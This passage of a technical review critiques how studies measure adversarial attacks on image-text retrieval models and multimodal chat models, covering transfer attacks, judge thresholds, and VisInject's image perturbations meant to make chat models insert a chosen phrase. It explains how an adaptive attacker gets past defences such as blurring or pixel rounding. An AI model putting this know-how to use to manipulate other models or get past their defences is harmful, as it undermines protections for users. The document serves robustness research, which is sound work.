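A milder form of overlap affects attacks that compute a new perturbation for each picture. Ren and colleagues compared settings for SimVLA, such as the amount of noise used when choosing a word, by how well attacks made on ALBEF worked against CLIP-ViT on Flickr30K. The main results include the same pictures and pair of models. A real attacker without access to the target couldn't compare settings this way, and choosing the best one on the test data makes the final success rate slightly too high. This bias can hardly explain SimVLA's 20-point lead over SGA, especially as SimVLA also leads on other targets and on COCO.

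### Weak attacks make models look robust

A success rate depends on the attack used, so a low rate doesn't put an upper limit on the damage other attacks could do. If one attack breaks 10 per cent of a model's correct matches, the model is vulnerable on at least those, and a better attack might break many more.

An image attack computed on CLIP-CNN makes CLIP-ViT lose 0.74 per cent of its correct matches, but the same attack with the same budget makes it lose 69.57 per cent when computed with full access to CLIP-ViT. A reader who saw only the first figure might think CLIP-ViT was almost immune to such attacks.

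Transfer scores can also mislead in comparisons between models, because an attack may do less damage to a model that differs more from the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues conclude from ETU's results that models with a vision transformer are more robust to universal perturbations than those with a convolutional network. In text retrieval on Flickr30K, a pattern computed on CLIP's ResNet50 version does much less damage to ViT-B/16 (9.33 per cent) than to ResNet101 (37.04 per cent), but ResNet101 is also much more like the surrogate. When the researchers computed patterns with full access to each model, ViT-B/16 still did better than ResNet50, but the two lost 88.47 and 95.79 per cent of their correct matches respectively.

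A stricter measure counts a query as robust only if the model answers it correctly under each of several attacks. This can't be calculated from published averages, because two attacks with the same success rate may succeed on different queries.

### Attacks adapted to a defence

A defence needs a test against an attacker who knows about it. If a program applies a transformation $g$ to every picture before the encoder $f_I$ processes it, the attack should include that step:

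$$\min_{v'}\ \cos\big(f_I(g(v')),\,f_T(t')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|v'-v\|_\infty\le\epsilon_v$$

Attacks of this kind are called adaptive. If $g$ is random, the attacker can average over many versions of it. If $g$ rounds the pixel values, small changes to a picture often have no effect on the output, so PGD can't calculate which direction to move in. The attack may then fail even though damaging changes exist. An attacker can avoid this by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation when computing the changes.

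In Fang and colleagues' tests, C-PGC, with full access to ALBEF, succeeds 90.13 per cent of the time in text retrieval on Flickr30K. Blurring each picture by averaging neighbouring pixels reduces the rate to 29.09 per cent. This drop may overstate the strength of the defence, because they appear to have trained the attack's pattern without the blur. An attacker who expected the blur could include it in training and look for a coarser pattern that survives it. Until someone has tried this, the 29.09 per cent shows only how well the blur works against the original pattern.

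Testing a defence also requires scoring it on unaltered inputs. DiffPure adds noise to a picture and then restores it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images. The C-PGC attack, computed on ALBEF, succeeds against the model X-VLM 20.53 per cent of the time with no defence but 66.06 per cent with DiffPure.

DiffPure itself probably caused most of those extra losses. In X-VLM's text retrieval results, the undefended rate and all seven defended rates equal whole numbers divided by 984, apparently the number of pictures X-VLM matched correctly with no attack or defence. That would mean 202 lost matches without DiffPure and 650 with it. If DiffPure changes a picture so much that X-VLM no longer matches it correctly, the calculation counts the lost match as a success for the attack.

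### SimVLA on attack-resistant encoders

Ren and colleagues also tested TeCoA and FARE, two versions of CLIP trained to resist attacks, again with attacks computed on ALBEF. The results seem to show that this training makes CLIP easier to attack. SGA's success rate in text retrieval at R@1 is 32.39 per cent on plain CLIP-ViT, 41.60 on FARE and 58.00 on TeCoA.

These figures probably don't measure the same thing. All 16 text retrieval rates for TeCoA and FARE are multiples of 0.1 per cent, and all 16 image retrieval rates are multiples of 0.02 per cent, as expected if they were calculated over all 1,000 picture queries and all 5,000 caption queries respectively. The rates for plain CLIP-ViT instead fit a calculation over only the queries it originally answered correctly, which matches Ren and colleagues' definition.

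The figures for TeCoA and FARE can hardly be score drops either. SimVLA's image retrieval rate on TeCoA is 75.32 per cent, and a model can't lose 75 points unless it starts with at least 75. Plain CLIP-ViT's clean recall was apparently only 62.08 per cent, and training for resistance usually lowers clean scores. The figures are most likely error rates, which include queries that these models get wrong without any attack. This is an inference from the numbers, since Ren and colleagues don't mention a change of measure.

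For a fairer comparison, the next table also gives the highest error rate that plain CLIP-ViT could have under each attack. The actual rate is lower if the attack turned any wrong answers into right ones.

| Attack and task, R@1 | CLIP-ViT, as printed | CLIP-ViT, highest possible error rate | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA, text retrieval | 32.39 | 44.9 | 41.60 | 58.00 |
| SimVLA, text retrieval | 52.52 | 61.3 | 52.20 | 64.60 |
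| SGA, image retrieval | 44.07 | 65.3 | 61.76 | 70.60 |
| SimVLA, image retrieval | 60.24 | 75.3 | 68.36 | 75.32 |

Most of FARE's apparent disadvantage disappears, and it may even make fewer errors than plain CLIP. TeCoA still has high error rates, but without its clean score we can't tell how many of the errors the attack caused. SimVLA lowered TeCoA's text retrieval score by 39.6 points if TeCoA matched 75 per cent of the pictures correctly before the attack, but by only 14.6 points if it matched 50 per cent.

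Comparisons between attacks on the same encoder don't have this problem, because the clean errors are the same for each attack. SimVLA is the strongest on both encoders. SGA comes second at R@1, three to five points ahead of DRA and SA-AET, although both beat SGA on plain CLIP-ViT. An improvement on one target may therefore not carry over to another.

The test also has little to do with what TeCoA and FARE were trained for, since they were trained on altered pictures and most of the damage from attacks transferred from ALBEF to CLIP seems to come from the replaced word. In Schlarmann and colleagues' captioning tests, where the attacker altered only the picture and had full access to the model, TeCoA and FARE encoders both preserved far more of the CIDEr score than plain CLIP. An equivalent retrieval test would leave the captions unchanged, compute the attack on each encoder separately, and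 report recall before and after the attack.

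## Attacks measured on multimodal chat models

A multimodal chat model answers in free text instead of ranking captions or choosing from fixed labels, so researchers who attack one have to decide what to ask it and how to tell from the answer whether the attack worked. Suppose a model describes an altered version of the beach photograph as "a woman and a horse by the sea". The attack could count as a success because the answer changed or because it is wrong, or as a failure because the attacker wanted a different wrong answer. Studies from 2026 use different criteria and report success rates from below 1 per cent to 97 per cent.

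### Asking whether picture and text match

Ren and colleagues asked nine chat models whether the text matched the picture in altered Flickr30K pairs. Each attack had used ALBEF to alter the pairs, replacing one word and changing the picture by up to 2/255. The prompt told the model to answer "mismatch" only if a main object or key attribute was clearly absent or contradicted, and to give a reason. A program counted the attack as successful if the reply contained the "mismatch" label, without checking the reason.

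The table shows the success rates in per cent. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 received 1,000 pairs per attack, and the other models 5,000.

| Chat model | SGA | DRA | SA-AET | SimVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.70 | 50.34 | 52.28 | 68.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.60 | 51.12 | 51.38 | 70.58 |
| LLaVA-Mistral-7B | 91.08 | 90.14 | 90.20 | 94.12 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 69.01 | 61.48 | 62.03 | 72.76 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 68.57 | 61.58 | 61.44 | 72.43 |
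| GPT-5 nano | 32.92 | 18.06 | 17.96 | 34.57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.44 | 22.86 | 22.66 | 49.53 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.70 | 32.20 | 31.50 | 56.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.03 | 19.57 | 19.24 | 45.16 |

SimVLA has the highest attack success rate on every model, but "mismatch" is the correct answer whenever the new word makes the caption false. The attack's success rate against a model that answered every question correctly would therefore equal the share of altered captions that no longer fit their pictures.

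A model that overlooks the false word, however, looks robust. GPT-5 nano has a lower rate than the much more capable GPT-5.4 under every attack. Ren and colleagues conclude that the GPT-5 models are more robust than the GPT-4.1 models, but the same figures could also result from the GPT-5 models accepting more false captions.

The ranking of the attacks also suggests that the words matter more than the pixels. DRA and SA-AET usually transfer better than SGA in retrieval, but they do worse than SGA on all nine chat models, and on GPT-5 mini their rates are less than half of SGA's. One explanation is that SGA picks more words that clearly misdescribe the picture. DRA and SA-AET choose words in similar ways, and their rates are within two points of each other on every model.

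To separate these effects, researchers would have to ask the same question about four versions of each pair. Suppose a model answers "mismatch" at these (invented) rates:

| | Original caption | Altered caption |
|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 8% | 38% |
| Altered picture | 11% | 43% |

Ren and colleagues' method would give the attack a success rate of 43 per cent. But 8 per cent of pairs fail without any attack, and altering the picture adds only 3 to 5 points. People would also have to judge how many of the altered captions are false. If 30 per cent are false, most of the "mismatch" answers in the top right cell could be correct.

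Ren and colleagues report results only with both the image and the text altered. They calculate success rates as a share of all valid answers, so pairs that the model would have rejected without the attack count as successes. This could matter most for LLaVA-Mistral-7B, whose rates of 90 to 94 per cent vary little between attacks. The model may answer "mismatch" to most pairs, which could be checked by testing it on unaltered ones.

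SimVLA's 4.1-point lead over SGA on GPT-5.5 is also uncertain. For two independent samples of 1,000, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would be about ±4.3 points. Comparing the attacks pair by pair could narrow that interval, but the 1,000 pairs may cover only about 200 pictures, which would widen it.

### Comparing a description with a threshold

In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem of false captions by asking for a description, so they alter only the picture. Their attack, DeBias-Attack, tries to remove the part of each pixel change that reflects peculiarities of the surrogate. It estimates that part by also computing an attack on a blurry average of the dataset's pictures, which contains almost nothing recognizable.

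The attack was computed on ALBEF with a budget of 8/255, and five chat models were asked to describe each picture within 50 words. CLIP then measured the similarity between picture and description. An attack counted as successful if this similarity was below the chat model's average for unaltered pictures. Each cell below gives the figure for SA-AET first and DeBias-Attack second.

| Chat model | Success rate (%) | Mean similarity | Success rate averaged over thresholds (%) |
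|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 3.70 / 10.50 | 0.3108 / 0.2973 | 44.74 / 51.29 |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.90 / 30.80 | 0.3151 / 0.3017 | 42.69 / 49.08 |
| Claude 3.5 | 52.71 / 67.71 | 0.3123 / 0.2981 | 44.05 / 50.95 |
| GPT-4o | 58.70 / 67.46 | 0.3390 / 0.3299 | 31.18 / 35.53 |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.36 / 62.37 | 0.3328 / 0.3264 | 34.05 / 37.11 |

Setting the threshold at the clean average makes these success rates look high. Unless the similarities are very unevenly spread, about half of the unaltered pictures fall below that average, so an attack that did nothing would score about 50 per cent. SA-AET's 52.71 per cent on Claude 3.5 is barely higher, while DeBias-Attack's 67.71 per cent does suggest a real effect.

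The rates for BLIP-2 and Qwen2-VL are harder to explain. If only 3.70 per cent of BLIP-2's descriptions fell below the clean average, the attack probably made its descriptions match the pictures better. Perhaps the threshold was not the one the paper describes.

The last column averages the success rate over thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40, so that the result doesn't depend on a single choice. But it adds almost nothing to the mean similarity $\bar{s}$. A description with similarity $s$ in this range falls below a share $(0.40-s)/0.20$ of the thresholds, so if nearly all descriptions are in the range, the average success rate is about

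$$\frac{0.40-\bar{s}}{0.20}$$

For Claude 3.5 under DeBias-Attack, this gives exactly the printed figure of 50.95 per cent, and the other nine results are within 0.7 points of the printed ones. The averaged rate therefore also depends on how well a model's descriptions match the pictures without an attack. BLIP-2 is the most affected model by this measure but the least affected by the single threshold.

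Yu and colleagues' image-by-image comparison is more informative. For each image, the attack that leads to the lower similarity wins, and ties don't count. DeBias-Attack beat SA-AET by 603 images to 252 with BLIP-2, 634 to 354 with Qwen2-VL, 322 to 158 with Claude 3.5, 576 to 347 with GPT-4o, and 549 to 420 with GPT-4o mini. Even the closest result, a win rate of 56.66 per cent with GPT-4o mini, is unlikely to be due to chance.

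These counts are good evidence that DeBias-Attack is the stronger of the two attacks, and they don't depend on a threshold. They don't show how much damage it does, because a win by 0.001 counts as much as a win by 0.1. The damage would be clearer if each attacked description were also compared with a description of the unaltered picture and with descriptions written for other pictures. If CLIP scored the descriptions against the altered pictures rather than the originals, correct descriptions could have been penalized, as with CLIPScore.

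### Scoring with a judge or keywords

Many recent studies use a second language model, called a judge, to score the chat model's answers. Many of the attacks are targeted and designed to make the chat model describe one picture as if it were another.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tests such an attack, VISTA, on GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. VISTA covers parts of a picture and uses the changes in a chat model's answers to estimate which regions matter. It then computes the pixel changes on eight public image encoders. One version, VISTA-Victim, sends the covered pictures to the model under attack and needs 121 queries per picture. The other, VISTA-Proxy, sends them to a public model instead. The test used 100 pairs of pictures and a budget of 16/255 for the pixel changes.

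The chat model describes both the altered picture and the target picture, and the judge rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A rating of at least 0.3 counts as a success. As a separate measure, GPT-4o checks how many of three keywords for the target the description mentions or implies. The table gives VISTA-Victim's success rates in per cent under each rule:

| Rule | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
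|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating at least 0.3 | 97 | 85 | 70 |
| At least 0.5 | 69 | 59 | 31 |
| At least 0.7 | 45 | 40 | 11 |
| At least 0.8 | 28 | 29 | 7 |
| At least one keyword | 91 | 80 | 78 |
| At least two keywords | 39 | 29 | 28 |
| All three keywords | 22 | 17 | 13 |

The headline rate of 97 per cent on GPT-5 falls to 28 per cent under the strictest threshold, with the same pictures and answers. *Beyond Random Starts* (2026) gives its judge a scale on which 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with a different perspective or missing details, and 0.7 to 0.8 means the core meaning agrees. If VISTA's judge used a similar scale, an answer rated 0.3 might not be clearly about the target's subject.

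However, a human check supports the lower threshold. Three people who did not know the judge's verdicts decided whether each of 300 answers to VISTA-Proxy's pictures matched the target. The majority of the three accepted 77.7 per cent of the answers and the judge accepted 79.3 per cent, and the majority and the judge agreed on 93.7 per cent. People apparently accept many descriptions that the judge rates well below 0.8. The attack often changes what a model says the picture is about, but much less often makes it give the target's details.

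The wording of the request matters little. Across four prompts asking for a description, VISTA-Proxy's rates on each chat model varied by at most three points, which is three pictures in a test of 100 pairs.

The rule for counting successes can also change which attack looks best. On GPT-5, VISTA-Victim scores 97 per cent by the judge's ratings and an earlier method, M-Attack, scores 96 per cent. But when success requires two keywords, M-Attack leads by 63 per cent to 39. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, VISTA-Victim leads under both rules, by 70 per cent to 9 with the judge and by 28 per cent to 4 with two keywords.

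Papers use different default thresholds. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 0.5 and also reports results at stricter thresholds. At 0.8, its attack succeeds 19 per cent of the time on average across Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 Fast, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-5 mini, compared with 11 per cent for M-Attack. The gap between this 19 per cent and VISTA's 97 per cent mostly reflects the difference in thresholds.

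### When the judge changes

Changing the judge can affect results as much as changing the threshold. *Beyond Random Starts* tested a better starting point for an existing attack and had Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Terra score the same answers. The average rating improved equally under both judges, but the success rate at a threshold of 0.5 improved less under the more lenient one, which had already counted most answers as successes with the original starting point.

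Studies of whether chat models comply with harmful requests report similar disagreements between judges. In *MUSE* (2026), GPT-4o labelled 23 of 190 answers as compliant (12.1 per cent), while GPT-5.2 labelled only 9 (4.7 per cent). The two judges still agreed on 83.7 per cent of the answers, so high agreement doesn't guarantee similar success rates when successes are rare.

*The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of refusals, found that three judges scoring the same stored answers gave success rates that differed by a factor of two to four. The judges disagreed mainly about whether partly finished code counted as a success. The differences between test conditions had the same direction and roughly the same size with every judge, so comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons between studies.

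The definition of success can matter even more than the judge. Liu and Lao (2026), in *VisInject*, tried to make four public chat models include a chosen phrase, such as a web address, in their answers to ordinary questions. They compared 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the original picture and one to a version altered by up to 16/255:

| What counts as success | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| A program finds that the wording changed | 66.4% |
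| A judge finds a substantial or complete change | 46.6% |
| A judge finds any trace of the chosen phrase's content | 0.756% |
| The phrase appears word for word | 0.030% |

Only two answers contained the phrase word for word. The program found no change in any of BLIP-2's answers, which make up a third of the pairs, so it must have counted nearly every answer from the other three models as changed. Liu and Lao checked their judge against another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, though they call this a calibration against a human labeller. Agreement between the two models can't rule out errors that both share.

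### What carries over from the four tasks

Asking whether a picture and a text match is close to visual entailment with two labels, so the same four before-and-after counts apply once researchers have checked the correct label for each altered pair.

Asking a model to describe an image is closer to captioning and, like captioning, has no natural pass mark. Scoring only whether the wording changed has the same weakness as counting the boxes that move in grounding. Researchers also need the model to describe the unaltered image a second time, as a baseline.

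Chat models have no direct counterpart to Recall@K, and attack success rates on retrieval don't predict those on chat models. In Ren and colleagues' tests, SGA, DRA and SA-AET rank differently on retrieval than on chat models. The tests also don't show that pixel changes of 2/255, the usual limit for retrieval attacks, have much effect on current chat models.

VISTA's results at smaller budgets suggest the effect may be small. At 8/255, VISTA-Victim succeeds on GPT-5 82 per cent of the time and on Gemini-3.5-Flash 46 per cent, but on Claude Sonnet 4.6 no more than 5 per cent. At 4/255, its success rates on the three models are 26, 11 and 1 per cent. An untargeted attack has an easier goal, so it might do better, but testing that would require altering only the pictures.

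Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't clearly protect it. VISTA-Proxy's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 64 per cent in the ordinary setting and 60 per cent with extended thinking. With 100 pairs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Clean baselines, budgets and the attacker's access matter as much for chat models as for older models. Because chat models answer in free text, researchers also need to publish the answers. Liu and Lao released all their pairs of answers with the judge's verdicts, so other researchers can apply a different rule to them without repeating the attack.
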